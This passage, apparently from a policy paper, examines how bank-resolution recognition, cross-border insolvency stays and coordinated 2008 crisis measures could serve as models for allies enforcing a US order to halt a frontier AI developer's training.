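- British creditors would fare worse than similar creditors in the home country;
- recognition would have material fiscal implications for Britain;
- recognition would breach the Human Rights Act.

A recognised action has the same force as a resolution by the Bank of England, so the public law rule no longer blocks it. Britain has made one exception for foreign policy. Since December 2022 the Bank has had no duty to decide on a request about a bank that is under Russia sanctions or controlled by a sanctioned person, as Better Regulation's *Disapplication of Banking Act 2009 requirement to recognise third-country resolution actions* (2022) records.

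The European Union's 2014 recovery and resolution directive has grounds of refusal very similar to Britain's, since Britain was a member when it wrote its own. Regulators in the EU countries where the foreign bank operates try to decide together, and if they can't agree, each decides for its own country. Guo (2020), in *Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions*, considers these provisions advanced but too simple, because they don't address matters such as a general freeze on creditors' claims. The directive also provides for treaties with other countries, but Guo found no treaty anywhere that deals specifically with resolution. In the United States and Japan, courts decide whether to recognize a foreign resolution. Guo found a serious gap in the American rules, which exclude foreign banks that have branches in the United States.

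Britain has used its power to recognise foreign bank resolutions once. In December 2016 the Ukrainian authorities took over PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, and imposed losses on four English-law loans worth $595 million. The Treasury minister approved recognition on 14 May 2021 (Glen, 2021, in *PrivatBank (Recognition of Third-Country Resolution Action) Instrument 2021*), nearly four and a half years after the takeover. Ukraine had filed its request in 2017, according to the Ukrainian broker Concorde's *Bank of England recognizes Privatbank bail-in* (2021). Cull says there was no time pressure, so an urgent decision would probably be faster. But the Bank of England also had to learn how Ukraine's system worked before it could compare the two regimes.

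The Bank now publishes a list of the information it wants, which includes the foreign statute, the order in which creditors bear losses and the treatment of British creditors. A British regulator considering an American halt order would need similar information, including the order's legal basis, the evidence of danger, the activities covered and the end or review date. It would also want proof that the American machines had stopped. This would correspond to the rule on British creditors, because no minister would want to close a data centre in Wales while one in Virginia kept training the same model.

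The comparability test would be harder to adapt. The Bank can compare a foreign resolution with what it would have done itself, but Britain has no regime for halting AI development to compare a foreign order with. Parliament would have to create one before it could sensibly tell a regulator to recognise other countries' orders.

### Goldman Sachs and the Portuguese central bank

Recognition is much stronger inside the EU, where one member state's measures take effect in the others without a separate decision. The German regulator BaFin states in *Cross-border group resolution and relations with third countries* that these measures are as effective in Germany as those of Germany's own authority.

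The UK Supreme Court considered this kind of recognition in *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018), when Britain was still in the EU. In June 2014 an investment fund called Oak Finance lent about $785 million to the Portuguese bank Banco Espírito Santo. The parties chose English law and English courts for the contract, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Supreme Court rules that English Court has no jurisdiction* (2018). The bank collapsed within weeks. In August the Portuguese central bank moved most of the failed bank's business to a new bank, Novo Banco, and the Oak debt appeared to go with it.

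In December the central bank decided that the debt had never been transferred. The terms of the transfer excluded debts to large shareholders of the old bank, and the central bank believed that Oak had been acting for Goldman Sachs, which it considered to be such a shareholder. Goldman and other investors sued Novo Banco in London. They accepted that an English court had to recognise the August transfer, but argued that it did not have to recognise the December decision.

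The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. English courts had to give the transfer whatever effect it had in Portuguese law, including the effect of the later decision. Novo Banco had therefore never taken on the debt or the clause choosing English courts, and anyone who objected had to go to court in Portugal. Lord Sumption reasoned that a European system for failing banks could work only if other states recognised the home state's measures as widely as possible.

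A government with a halt order could hope for little more deference than the English courts showed in *Novo Banco*. Portugal's central bank had reinterpreted its own measure after four months, at the expense of powerful investors with an English contract, and the judges still followed it because an EU directive required them to. Since Brexit, Portugal has had to ask the Bank of England for recognition like any other country. The case therefore shows what allies could achieve with a binding agreement, but it is little evidence of how British courts would treat an American order without one.

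### Writing recognition into contracts

Regulators had banks agree to foreign measures by contract so that they would not have to wait for every parliament to legislate. In November 2014, 18 large banks signed a protocol drafted by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for derivatives. Each bank agreed that if another signatory went into resolution, it would respect a temporary stay on ending its contracts with that signatory, even if the law governing those contracts did not recognise the stay. The stay gives the authorities time to sell or recapitalise the bank, and the FSB's standard suggests a limit of two business days. A year later the banks extended the arrangement to securities financing, such as lending against bonds.

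Investment funds had less reason to sign, because they would lose the right to end contracts early, and many of them answered to no banking regulator. The FSB sought to reach them through rules for the banks they traded with. British and American regulators now require large banks to include terms giving up this right in many of their contracts, so a fund that refuses the terms can't easily trade with those banks. The American rules were issued in 2017 and took effect in stages from 2019. The EU similarly requires its banks to include a clause in many debt contracts under foreign law in which the creditor accepts that the debt may be bailed in.

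A judge who enforces such a clause is holding private parties to their contract and doesn't have to enforce a foreign regulator's command, which makes the technique attractive for AI. A contract between a developer and a cloud company in Wales could say that if the US government issues a halt order and a named British regulator confirms that it is genuine, the cloud company must preserve the weights and may suspend the developer's machines at once without owing the developer damages. The developer's contracts with its British customers would need a similar term.

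The cloud clause might even work faster than the banking clause it is based on, since the cloud company could cut off the machines without going to court. The developer could still sue, but it would have accepted in writing the risk of being cut off.

Developers would be unlikely to accept such a clause in their cloud contracts voluntarily. Governments could require cloud companies to include it, as they required banks to include bail-in clauses, or the United States could make it a condition for exporting advanced chips. Bail-in clauses apply only to newly issued debt, and a cloud clause would likewise not cover existing long contracts unless the companies agreed to change them. It would also not cover data centres that developers own and run themselves. The nearest equivalent there would be a clause in the electricity contract, which is cruder, and the power company would need some persuading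 to include it.

### Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary

Britain's response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was the fastest foreign response to a bank failure in recent years, and it did not involve recognising American resolution measures. On the afternoon of Friday 10 March, American officials told the Bank of England that they were closing the bank, which was based in California and had many technology customers. Its British subsidiary was a separate company, but it relied on its parent for technology, and customers had withdrawn 30% of the subsidiary's deposits in a day.

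The Bank of England announced that it would put the subsidiary into insolvency unless something changed. Buyers came forward over the weekend. The Bank used its own powers to write off the subsidiary's capital instruments and sell its shares to HSBC for £1 by 7am on Monday. German authorities used their own powers over the German branch.

This is the banking version of a matching order. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that it took less than 72 hours, even though officials had done little planning for this particular bank. They had general procedures and staff who had practised them, and they knew whom to call in Washington. The case suggests that an ally with a suitable statute and trained staff can act within a weekend. It is weaker evidence that the ally would want to, because Britain had a strong reason to deal with a failing bank on its own territory, whereas a British AI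 site might be profitable when the American order arrived.

### Crisis management groups

Regulators arrange how they will cooperate on the largest international banks before a crisis. The FSB's standard calls for each bank to have a crisis management group of supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities and finance ministries from the home country and the main host countries. The members sign an agreement on what each will do and how they will share confidential information. They also write a resolution plan, review it every year and look for legal obstacles. Britain hosts groups for three banks and takes part in 18 others. Officials also run simulations, partly because staff change jobs and their replacements don't know each other.

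An equivalent group for the hypothetical developer should include someone from each country who can order a shutdown, and the experts who test models. Under the AI Kill Switch bill, the American members would come from the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce. Britain would send officials from the department responsible for the cyber bill, with the AI Security Institute as adviser. France would send someone from the prime minister's office, and Japan could send an observer until it has its own shutdown power.

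The group could keep a list of where the developer's data centres and copies of the weights are located, and draft orders for each country. It could also agree in advance on the evidence each government would need. These preparations would probably save more time than any change to the courts. However, a foreign spy who obtained the list would know where to find the weights, so some governments might refuse to share one.

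### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank with major operations in London and New York, came closer to testing the whole system than any other bank of its size. The plan was to act only on the parent company in Switzerland. The parent's bonds would have become shares, and the foreign subsidiaries would have stayed open.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | The Swiss regulator, FINMA, begins intensive meetings of the crisis management group |
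| October 2022 | Customers withdraw up to CHF 15 billion a day, and officials start detailed contingency planning |
| November 2022 | FINMA values the bank for a possible bail-in and invites the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to join the group |
| Wednesday 15 March 2023 | The bank asks the Swiss central bank for emergency money, and the authorities issue a joint statement that evening |
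| Saturday 18 March, morning | Group members receive near-final drafts of the resolution documents |
| Sunday 19 March | UBS agrees to buy Credit Suisse, and FINMA does not use the plan |
| Monday 20 March | Planned reopening of the bank if resolution had gone ahead |

FINMA gave foreign regulators English translations of the German drafts while it was still writing them. It also cut the time it needed to carry out the plan from 7–10 days to five. The Bank of England was preparing to announce recognition at the same moment as the Swiss order, so the delay in Britain might have been almost zero. This is the most encouraging episode in banking for a halt order, although it took about nine months of preparation and years of earlier cooperation.

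The Swiss government preferred the merger because it feared that a bail-in would frighten markets already nervous about American banks. The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because resolution had been a workable alternative. But the FSB had created the framework itself, and nobody knows whether the resolution plan would have worked. A government with a halt order ready to sign might likewise hesitate and accept a last-minute promise from the developer.

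The FSB did find obstacles, including one in US securities law. American investors held many of the bonds, and turning those bonds into new shares counts as a sale under that law. Credit Suisse would have had to register the shares or qualify for an exemption. The SEC doesn't confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank had to rely on its lawyers' opinion, and SEC staff doubted that a bank could prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend. In 2024 the FSB was still working on the problem. The obstacle came from a law unrelated to bank failures, and the SEC had joined the group late, after its commissioners agreed to the terms. A halt order could meet similar unexpected obstacles, perhaps in employment or data protection law.

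The FSB also found that regulators may need to warn foreign authorities outside the group, even in countries where the bank has little business. Asian markets, for example, open first on a Monday. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be countries with spare chips that could take over the halted work.

### The written-off bonds

The merger left a dispute that has far outlasted the crisis. As part of the rescue, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16.5 billion of AT1 bonds, which are designed to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. FINMA said the government's support had triggered a write-off under the bonds' terms. About 3,000 investors challenged the order in around 360 proceedings, according to Lindemann Law, a law firm that represents some of them.

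On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a test case that the order had been unlawful. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the event described in the contracts had not happened. The court also found part of the government's emergency ordinance unconstitutional (JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025). It revoked the order but did not yet reverse the write-off, so investors still don't know whether they will get money or from whom (Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling*, 2025).

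FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. In March 2026, with the main appeal still pending, the court refused to give three investors confidential files about FINMA's talks with UBS (Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026). Switzerland has also received at least nine notices of claims under investment treaties, according to IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026).

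The write-off stayed in effect for two and a half years before a court called it unlawful, which would be long enough for most halts. The FSB's standard is designed to keep such measures in place, with courts compensating people for wrongful measures instead of reversing them. But an ally that shut down a data centre at American request might have to pay the compensation, and it could reasonably ask the United States to promise beforehand to cover it.

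FINMA lost partly because the parties could argue about whether the contractual event had occurred. A clause in a cloud contract would therefore leave much less to dispute if it applied when a named official signed an order, rather than when a model became "dangerous".

### How AI developers differ from banks

Banks need a licence, and supervisors inspect them constantly, so the regulators in a crisis management group may have known a bank's accounts and managers for years before anything goes wrong. AI developers generally need no licence to train a model. Governments test some models by agreement, but no foreign official has the routine access to a developer that the Bank of England had to Credit Suisse's British business. Unless a new law changed this, a similar group for AI would have to gather much of its information during the emergency.

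A failing bank also can't hold out for long. Credit Suisse and its customers relied on CHF 168 billion of central bank support that no private lender could have replaced over a weekend, so the bank's managers had little choice but to cooperate. A developer that defies a halt order, however, may have plenty of cash and customers. Governments could threaten to cut off its electricity, but a host government that supports the company will keep supplying it.

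Resolution usually gives the authorities control of the parent company as well. They can replace its managers, and the new managers then instruct the foreign subsidiaries in the ordinary way. The AI Kill Switch bill would let the government give orders to the developer, but not take it over. If Congress added that power, a government-appointed chief executive in California could tell the Welsh site to stop without asking a British court to enforce an American order. The site might still refuse, as Nexperia's Chinese factories did.

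Bank resolutions and AI halt orders differ most in what the host state gains by enforcing them. A resolution is meant to keep a bank's essential services running, so recognising one normally protects the host's depositors and businesses. Even so, Guo argues that national authorities often prefer to act alone and protect their own financial systems. A halt order would take a service away from the host's companies and leave an expensive data centre idle. If the host refused, local customers would keep the model, and the country might attract the work that had stopped in the United States.

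## Recognition of foreign insolvency proceedings and stays

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, the law immediately freezes its creditors' claims, and American courts apply that freeze worldwide. Large banks had to write a similar freeze into their derivatives contracts, but the bankruptcy freeze binds all creditors without their agreement. More than 60 countries have laws that let their courts support a foreign insolvency case within days. These laws cover ordinary companies, so they fit an AI developer better than the rules for banks do.

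### The automatic stay

Under section 362 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankruptcy filing stops creditors from suing the company over old debts or seizing its property, without a judge's order. Congressional notes reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Automatic stay* compare the filing to a temporary restraining order, except that the creditor must go to court to get the stay lifted.

American judges apply the stay to the company's property anywhere in the world. They can't send officers abroad to enforce it, but they can hold a creditor that violates it in contempt and fine it. Hollander and Graham point out in *US Bankruptcy Court Rules on Extraterritorial Scope of Automatic Stay* that the judge needs no help from a foreign court if the creditor has property in the United States. Most international banks and suppliers have American accounts or customers, so they usually obey.

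Creditors who don't obey a stay can hold out for years. Arcapita, a Bahraini investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in New York in March 2012. That June another Bahraini bank, BisB, kept about $10 million that it owed Arcapita, to offset money Arcapita owed it. Six days later Bahrain's central bank in effect backed the American stay by ordering BisB to return the money or ask the American court for permission to keep it. BisB did neither, and the central bank apparently didn't enforce its order. The American court ruled against BisB in 2021 and held it in contempt in February 2023, according to *In re Arcapita Bank B.S.C.(c), et al* (Lane, 2023).

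Governments are even harder to restrain. Kyrgyzstan took control of the Kumtor gold mine from a Canadian company in May 2021, and the mine's operating companies filed for bankruptcy in New York later that month. Jones Day's *Kumtor Gold Challenges the Practical Application of the Automatic Stay's Global Reach* (2021) describes the practical problems of enforcing the automatic stay against a sovereign. The court held Kyrgyzstan in contempt and awarded costs, but did not block the legal actions in Kyrgyzstan, according to the law firm Shumaker. Kyrgyzstan kept the mine under a 2022 settlement.

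### How the Model Law works

In 1997 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published its Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, a text that countries can enact as their own statute. Congress did so in 2005. The American version, in the U.S. Code (2014), works as follows:

1. The person in charge of the foreign case, called the foreign representative, files a petition with proof that the case exists. The judge may presume that the documents are authentic.
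2. Until the judge rules on the petition, the representative can ask for provisional relief, such as a freeze on seizures of the company's assets. The need must be urgent.
3. If the petition meets the formal requirements, the judge has to recognise the foreign case. It is a "main" proceeding if it is in the country where the company has the centre of its main interests, which the judge presumes to be where its registered office is. It is "non-main" if the company merely has a lasting place of business there.
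4. Recognition of a main proceeding brings an automatic stay on creditors. In a non-main proceeding, the judge decides what relief to give.
5. The judge can refuse any of this if it would be "manifestly contrary" to public policy, and can attach conditions to discretionary relief, such as a bond to protect creditors.

A judge asked to recognise a foreign insolvency case does not reconsider whether the foreign court was right to open it. But the resulting stay applies mostly within the judge's own country. Crowell & Moring's *Worldwide Application of Automatic Stay in Chapter 15 Is Not Necessarily Automatic* (2010) reports that a New York judge found that year that recognising a Kazakh bank's reorganisation had not stopped a creditor's arbitration abroad.

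UNCITRAL counts 62 states that have used the Model Law to reform their own insolvency laws, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. China, France, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland had not done so by September 2026, according to UNCITRAL's status table (2026). Adoption is only a rough guide to which states will recognise a foreign proceeding. Germany recognises most foreign insolvencies under its own code, while South Africa enacted the Model Law in 2000 but limited it to countries designated by its justice minister, who for many years designated none.

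Countries have been slow to adopt the model law. Australia published a proposal in 2002 and legislated in 2008. Hall & Wilcox's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency continues to be adopted* (2025) warned that Malaysia might also need several years, but Malaysia passed its law that year, as did Belize. India amended its insolvency code in April 2026 to allow a cross-border regime, but the government still had to issue the detailed rules (Mondaq, 2026). A model law on AI halts would probably also take decades to spread this far, unless a disaster made governments act faster.

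### Hanjin's ships

Hanjin Shipping, South Korea's largest container line, asked a Seoul court for protection from its creditors on 31 August 2016, and the court froze their claims the same day. In many countries, an unpaid fuel supplier or port can have a court seize a ship in harbour. By 5 September, 79 of Hanjin's roughly 140 ships could not get into port (Toh, 2016, *Hanjin Shipping Is Trying to Stop Its Ships From Being Seized*). The company planned to seek protection in about 10 countries that week and in 43 jurisdictions later.

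| Country | First protective order | Days after the Seoul filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 31 August | 0 |
| Britain | 6 September | 6 |
| United States | 6 September | 6 |
| Singapore | 9 September | 9 |
| Australia | 23 September | 23 |
| China | None | – |

Hanjin filed in New Jersey on Friday 2 September, and the judge held a hearing on Tuesday, after a holiday weekend. Thirteen ships were waiting outside American waters. The ships' suppliers argued that American law gave them stronger rights than Korean law, and that they would lose those rights once the ships unloaded and left. The judge had no time to settle this, so he let the ships enter under protection but forbade them to leave until he had heard more. None of the ships came in, and one turned around. Three days later he lifted the restriction and told the suppliers to pursue their claims in Korea. The U.S. Bankruptcy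 Court for the District of New Jersey's *Decision and Order with Respect to Motion of Maritime Lienholders for Reconsideration* (2016) rejected the suppliers' challenge on 20 September.

Singapore acted just as quickly, although it had not yet adopted the Model Law. Hanjin applied on 9 September, and the judge heard the case that afternoon. Lawyers for several creditors attended but had no instructions from their clients. The judge made a provisional order under his court's inherent power to manage its own cases, and left the full argument for later. In *Re Taisoo Suk (as foreign representative of Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd)* (Abdullah, 2016), he acknowledged that ships might unload and sail away before the next hearing. A provisional order can therefore decide a dispute in practice before the other side has made its case.

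Creditors seized the Hanjin California when it entered Sydney Harbour, before the Australian court had issued its order. Hanjin told the Hanjin Milano to anchor outside Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne. Shine reported that the Milano's crew were thought to have about two weeks of food. Hanjin applied to the Federal Court on 23 September and got an order protecting the Milano that day. The court granted full recognition on 11 November (Jagot 2016, *Tai-Soo Suk v Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd*).

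The judges in these three countries acted on the day of the application or the next working day. Most of the delay came earlier, while Hanjin's lawyers prepared to file in one country after another.

No order protected the fleet in China, and a ship called the Hanjin China was arrested in Shanghai over $874,620 in unpaid terminal fees. The Loadstar reported that court protection had prevented similar arrests in Germany, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Even in Korea, the stay did not prevent every seizure. Ships & Ports' *Hanjin vessel seized at Korean port* describes how an American fuel company persuaded a different Korean court to let it seize the Hanjin Xiamen. The stays also brought in no money. On 9 September Hanjin could pay to unload only four of the thirteen ships bound for American ports, and in February 2017 the Seoul court declared it bankrupt.

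Hanjin's ships avoided countries that had not issued a stay order. A defiant AI developer would instead move its work to countries that were not enforcing the halt, so gaps in coverage would matter more for a halt order than they did for Hanjin.

### Judgments, English debts and FTX

A court that recognises a foreign insolvency may still refuse to enforce some of the foreign court's judgments. In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), the people running an American bankruptcy had won judgments in New York against the promoters of a failed cashback scheme, who had not taken part in the case. The UK Supreme Court refused to enforce the judgments, even though the English courts had recognised the bankruptcy. The ordinary English rules required the defendants to have been present in the United States when the case began or to have submitted to its courts, and the judges held that the Model Law had not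 changed this.

UNCITRAL wrote another model law in 2018 to fill the gap. The British government's *Implementation of two UNCITRAL Model Laws on Insolvency Consultation* (2022) proposed adopting only part of it. Singapore's law ministry has accepted a recommendation to adopt it in full, together with a model law on corporate groups. In *7 July 2026 Article on Model Law Adoption* (2026), IWIRC expects Singapore to be the first country with both. The law on groups would help most with a company like the hypothetical developer, which operates abroad through subsidiaries.

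English courts also protect creditors whose contracts are under English law. Under the Gibbs rule, from an 1890 case about a French copper buyer, a foreign insolvency cannot cancel a debt governed by English law unless the creditor takes part in the proceedings. In 2018 the Court of Appeal refused to grant an Azerbaijani bank an indefinite stay against creditors who had rejected its restructuring, because a permanent stay would in effect have cancelled the debts. English courts may well be as wary of an AI halt with no end date as the French court was of the TikTok block.

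The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 led to a dispute between the Bahamas and the United States over who would run the case. On 10 November the Securities Commission of the Bahamas froze the assets of FTX's local subsidiary, and a Bahamian court appointed a liquidator. The next day more than 100 other FTX companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. On 12 November the Commission had digital assets moved to wallets it controlled, saying it needed to protect them. FTX's new American managers accused the Bahamian authorities of violating the bankruptcy stay. The Commission claimed the assets were worth $3.5 billion, while the managers valued them at no more than $296 million.

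FTX's US debtors and its Bahamian liquidators reached a cooperation agreement in January 2023, eight weeks after the transfer of FTX assets to the Bahamian securities regulator, and a full settlement at the end of that year. The Bahamas acted because it considered itself responsible for a company on its own territory, not because it wanted to protect FTX. Similarly, allies that all wanted to stop an AI developer could still disagree about who should hold the model weights.

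### A provisional pause for AI

The feature most worth copying is provisional relief, which a court can grant on a short filing before hearing full argument. The American government could file its halt order in the host state with a certificate that the order is genuine and a few pages on why waiting would be dangerous. A judge or regulator there could then pause the developer's machines for, say, 14 days and order the developer to preserve the model's weights. The host state would not have to decide on the first day whether the model is dangerous, which could take weeks.

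A pause should work particularly well for training, because engineers can restart a run from its last saved copy. If the pause were a mistake, the developer would mainly lose the use of its machines, and the host state could make the United States post a bond to cover that loss. Pausing a finished model would do more harm, since hospitals or banks might depend on it.

The host state should keep the first order narrow. Abdullah suspected that courts would be more willing to restrain someone than to order them to act. An order to stop the machines might therefore be easier to get on the first day than one to delete the weights or let in foreign inspectors. Renewals would also have to be limited, or a government could keep a foreign competitor idle with a series of weak applications.

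### Why regulators are exempt

Insolvency law provides a useful procedure for a halt order but not the legal basis for one. Its stays restrain private creditors but generally not regulators. The American statute exempts governments enforcing their "police or regulatory power". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* explains that the exemption applies when an agency is protecting public health and safety, but not when it is protecting its own financial interest. The American version of the Model Law also forbids judges to use provisional relief to block a regulatory act.

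A developer therefore probably couldn't escape an American halt order by filing for bankruptcy, although the government might have to wait with other creditors to collect its fines. *Stay Doesn't Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (Kotler and Heaton, 2026) discusses a 2025 ruling on the exemption by a federal court in Pennsylvania.

But a halt order is itself a regulatory act, so the Model Law gives foreign courts no basis for enforcing it, and in England the public law rule would still be an obstacle. The English Court of Appeal decided a borderline case in 2010, after the collapse of Stanford International Bank, an Antiguan bank at the centre of a huge investment fraud. A Texas court had appointed a receiver over the bank's assets at the request of the American securities regulator. The English courts refused to recognise him because his appointment was meant to stop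 the fraud and protect investors and did not come from insolvency law. They recognised the bank's Antiguan liquidators instead. A halt order has even less to do with sharing out a company's assets among its creditors.

Hanjin also wanted the protection, and its own chief executive made the applications. A defiant developer would oppose a halt at every hearing. A parliament that copied the procedure would need to let the foreign government file the petition, and to give a local authority the power to switch off the machines if the developer ignored the ruling.

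## Short-selling bans and central bank action in 2008

In September 2008, 13 countries issued similar bans on short selling within four days. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Short sellers profit if the price falls, so regulators tend to suspect them when share prices collapse. No country asked another's courts to enforce its ban, and nearly every regulator used powers it already had.

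### Thirteen countries in four days

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September, and investors began dumping bank shares. On Thursday the board of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) agreed to ban investors from opening or increasing short positions in listed financial companies from midnight (FSA, 2008). On Friday the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned short selling in 799 financial companies with immediate effect (SEC, 2008). Other countries soon followed. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) covers 30 countries, 20 of which imposed bans.

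| Start of ban (2008) | Countries | Shares covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 September | Britain, United States, Canada, Ireland, Luxembourg, Switzerland | Financial companies |
| 20 September | Germany | Financial companies |
| 22 September | Australia, Belgium, France, Italy, Netherlands, Portugal | All companies in Australia, financial companies elsewhere |
| 24 September | Spain | All companies |
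| 1–30 October | South Korea, Norway, Greece, Denmark, Austria, Japan | All companies in South Korea, Greece and Japan, financial companies elsewhere |

The FSA amended its existing code on market abuse to include short selling of financial shares. O'Sullivan and Weingarten (2008), in *U.K. Prohibition on the Short Selling of Financial Stocks*, note that the change was to last until 16 January 2009. The SEC used a section of the Securities Exchange Act that lets it issue orders summarily in an emergency, as Mondaq's *SEC Issues Emergency Orders Banning Certain Short Selling Practices* (2008) explains. An order under that section could last no more than 30 days.

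The SEC announced that it was acting "in concert" with the FSA and that the two were consulting continuously. But their bans had different lengths and exemptions, so they don't seem to have agreed on much detail. The other countries' bans varied even more. Some countries banned only "naked" short selling, where the seller hasn't borrowed the shares, while others banned all short selling.

Regulators copied the bans faster because they feared that short sellers would move to markets without one. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *The FSA's Ban on Short-Selling*, Australian and Asian regulators acted largely to keep out short sellers from overseas, not because their own markets needed a ban. Companies wanted the protection too. Man Group, a hedge fund manager, asked the FSA to add it to the list of protected stocks, and the US list grew to include General Motors. Fewer companies would support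 a halt order, although a host country's own AI companies might be glad to see an American rival shut down.

The bans that other countries copied from the United States often outlasted the American one. The United States and Canada ended their bans on 8 October, and Greece, Denmark, Austria and Japan introduced theirs after that. Twelve of the 20 countries still had some form of ban in late June 2009. So if the United States lifted a halt order after three weeks because the model turned out to be safe, some allied orders might remain in force for months. An ally could avoid this by making its order expire when the American one does, unless a minister decides to renew it.

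### What the bans did to markets

Beber and Pagano collected daily prices for 16,491 shares from January 2008 to June 2009 to find out whether the bans had made trading harder and whether they had held up prices. The worldwide panic was affecting all shares, so simply comparing markets before and after the bans would have been misleading. But countries had started and ended their bans on different dates, and many had banned short selling only in financial companies, so the researchers could compare shares under a ban with exempt ones.

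They measured ease of trading mainly by the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell a share. In the United States, the median spread rose by 243% for banned shares and 54% for exempt ones. Across all countries, the simplest estimate was that a full ban widened the spread by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average spread of about 4%. A stricter estimate, which covered only countries with partial bans and allowed for each day's market conditions, was just under half a percentage point. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the bans widened the spread in every version of the analysis.

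Regulators might have banned short selling just when shares were becoming hard to trade for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers used earlier signs of financial stress in each country to predict which countries would introduce a ban, and they still found wider spreads. They also matched each banned share with an exempt one of similar size and price in the same country. The two groups' spreads were nearly the same until the ban began, then diverged.

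Outside the United States, shares covered by short-selling bans performed no better than exempt ones, and some estimates suggest they did worse. Prices also took longer to reflect bad news. American financial shares gained during the ban, but the US government announced its $700 billion bank rescue at about the same time, which could explain the gain. Many of the same regulators adopted a milder rule requiring traders to disclose large short positions, which seems to have made trading easier. On 31 December 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Reuters that the commission probably wouldn't impose the ban again.

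Not everyone agrees that the bans failed. Harris, Namvar and Phillips tried to separate the effect of the American ban from that of the bank rescue, and found in 2009 that the ban had raised share prices. Brunnermeier and Oehmke argued in 2008 that a temporary ban can be justified for a weak bank, because a falling share price may push it below its capital requirements and force it to sell assets cheaply. But most later research has found that bans make markets work worse. The Financial Services Authority opposed permanent restrictions in its February 2009 review, but wanted to keep the power to impose a ban in an emergency.

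Regulators in 2008 had no time to test the British and American view that short sellers were driving down bank shares, and that view was probably mostly wrong. An ally that matched a halt order within days would likewise be trusting American judgement without time to test it. This is another reason to begin with a provisional pause, like those insolvency courts grant.

### Ireland guarantees its banks

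On the night of 29 September, Irish ministers decided to guarantee the deposits and most of the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice Ireland's annual output. The ministers did not consult other European governments first.

The decision was as fast as the short-selling bans, but it caused trouble for Ireland's neighbours. Savers had a reason to move money from British banks to Irish ones, and British ministers complained. German chancellor Angela Merkel criticised the Irish approach at a summit on 4 October. The next day she promised that German savings were safe too. Other governments also extended their guarantees, partly to avoid losing deposits.

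Ireland's guarantee spread because countries that held back stood to lose money, whereas under a halt order the countries that joined would lose business. If France let the hypothetical company keep training and the Japanese work moved there, Japan would be under pressure to let the work resume. A single country that allowed training could undo an agreement among the others, just as Ireland's guarantee disrupted European banking within a week.

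### Four days of telephone calls

On 7 October, Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told colleagues about European governments' "remarkable lack of coordination", according to a transcript in the Star Tribune's *Bernanke's statements on Oct. 7, 2008 are really pretty remarkable* (2014). He wanted central banks to do better by cutting interest rates together.

Lanman (2008) reported how Bernanke arranged the joint rate cut. On the weekend of 4–5 October, he telephoned Jean-Claude Trichet of the European Central Bank (ECB) and Mervyn King of the Bank of England. The three kept talking on Monday. At 6am New York time on Tuesday, the heads of the Japanese and Canadian central banks joined them on a call to edit a joint statement that the Fed had drafted. The Fed's rate-setting committee met by video that evening and voted unanimously for the cut. The central banks announced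 it at 7am on Wednesday 8 October.

The Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England and the central banks of Canada and Sweden each cut their main rates by half a percentage point. The Swiss central bank joined them with a quarter-point cut. The Bank of Japan expressed strong support but made no cut, and China lowered its rate separately. The ECB's council decided by teleconference, according to the bank's *Monetary policy decisions* (2008). The Bank of Canada acted 13 days before its next scheduled decision.

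Bernanke thought the ECB mattered most. As late as mid-September, Trichet had described Europe's weakness as temporary, and the ECB was still worried about inflation. Bernanke told his colleagues a joint cut would help the ECB "get out of the corner" it had painted itself into. He said he might not have proposed an American cut that day without the chance to act together.

A joint announcement could help an AI halt in the same way. A British or French government that had spent years courting AI companies would be embarrassed to follow an American order a week later. It might find it easier to announce a halt at the same time as the United States, in a statement its own officials had helped write.

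Central banks could move this quickly because their parliaments had long before given them the power to set interest rates. Nobody has a legal right to a particular rate, so there was little basis for a court challenge. A halt order would fall mainly on one company, which would have lawyers and could sue to protect its property and contracts.

Acting quickly did not guarantee success here either. The Dow Jones share index fell about 18% that week, and the Fed cut rates again three weeks later.

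### Dollars for foreign central banks

Many European banks had borrowed dollars to buy American assets, and by 2008 they were struggling to renew those loans. Their central banks could create euros or pounds but not dollars, so the Fed supplied dollars through swap lines. In a swap, a foreign central bank sells its currency to the Fed for dollars and agrees to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its local banks and bears the loss if one of them doesn't repay.

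The Fed opened swap lines with 14 central banks between December 2007 and October 2008. On 29 September 2008 its committee met by conference call and raised the limits for nine of them to a total of $620 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008). On 11 October it voted to lend the central banks of Britain, the euro area, Japan and Switzerland as much as they needed for their dollar auctions. Later that month it added a swap line for New Zealand and lines of $30 billion each for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea.

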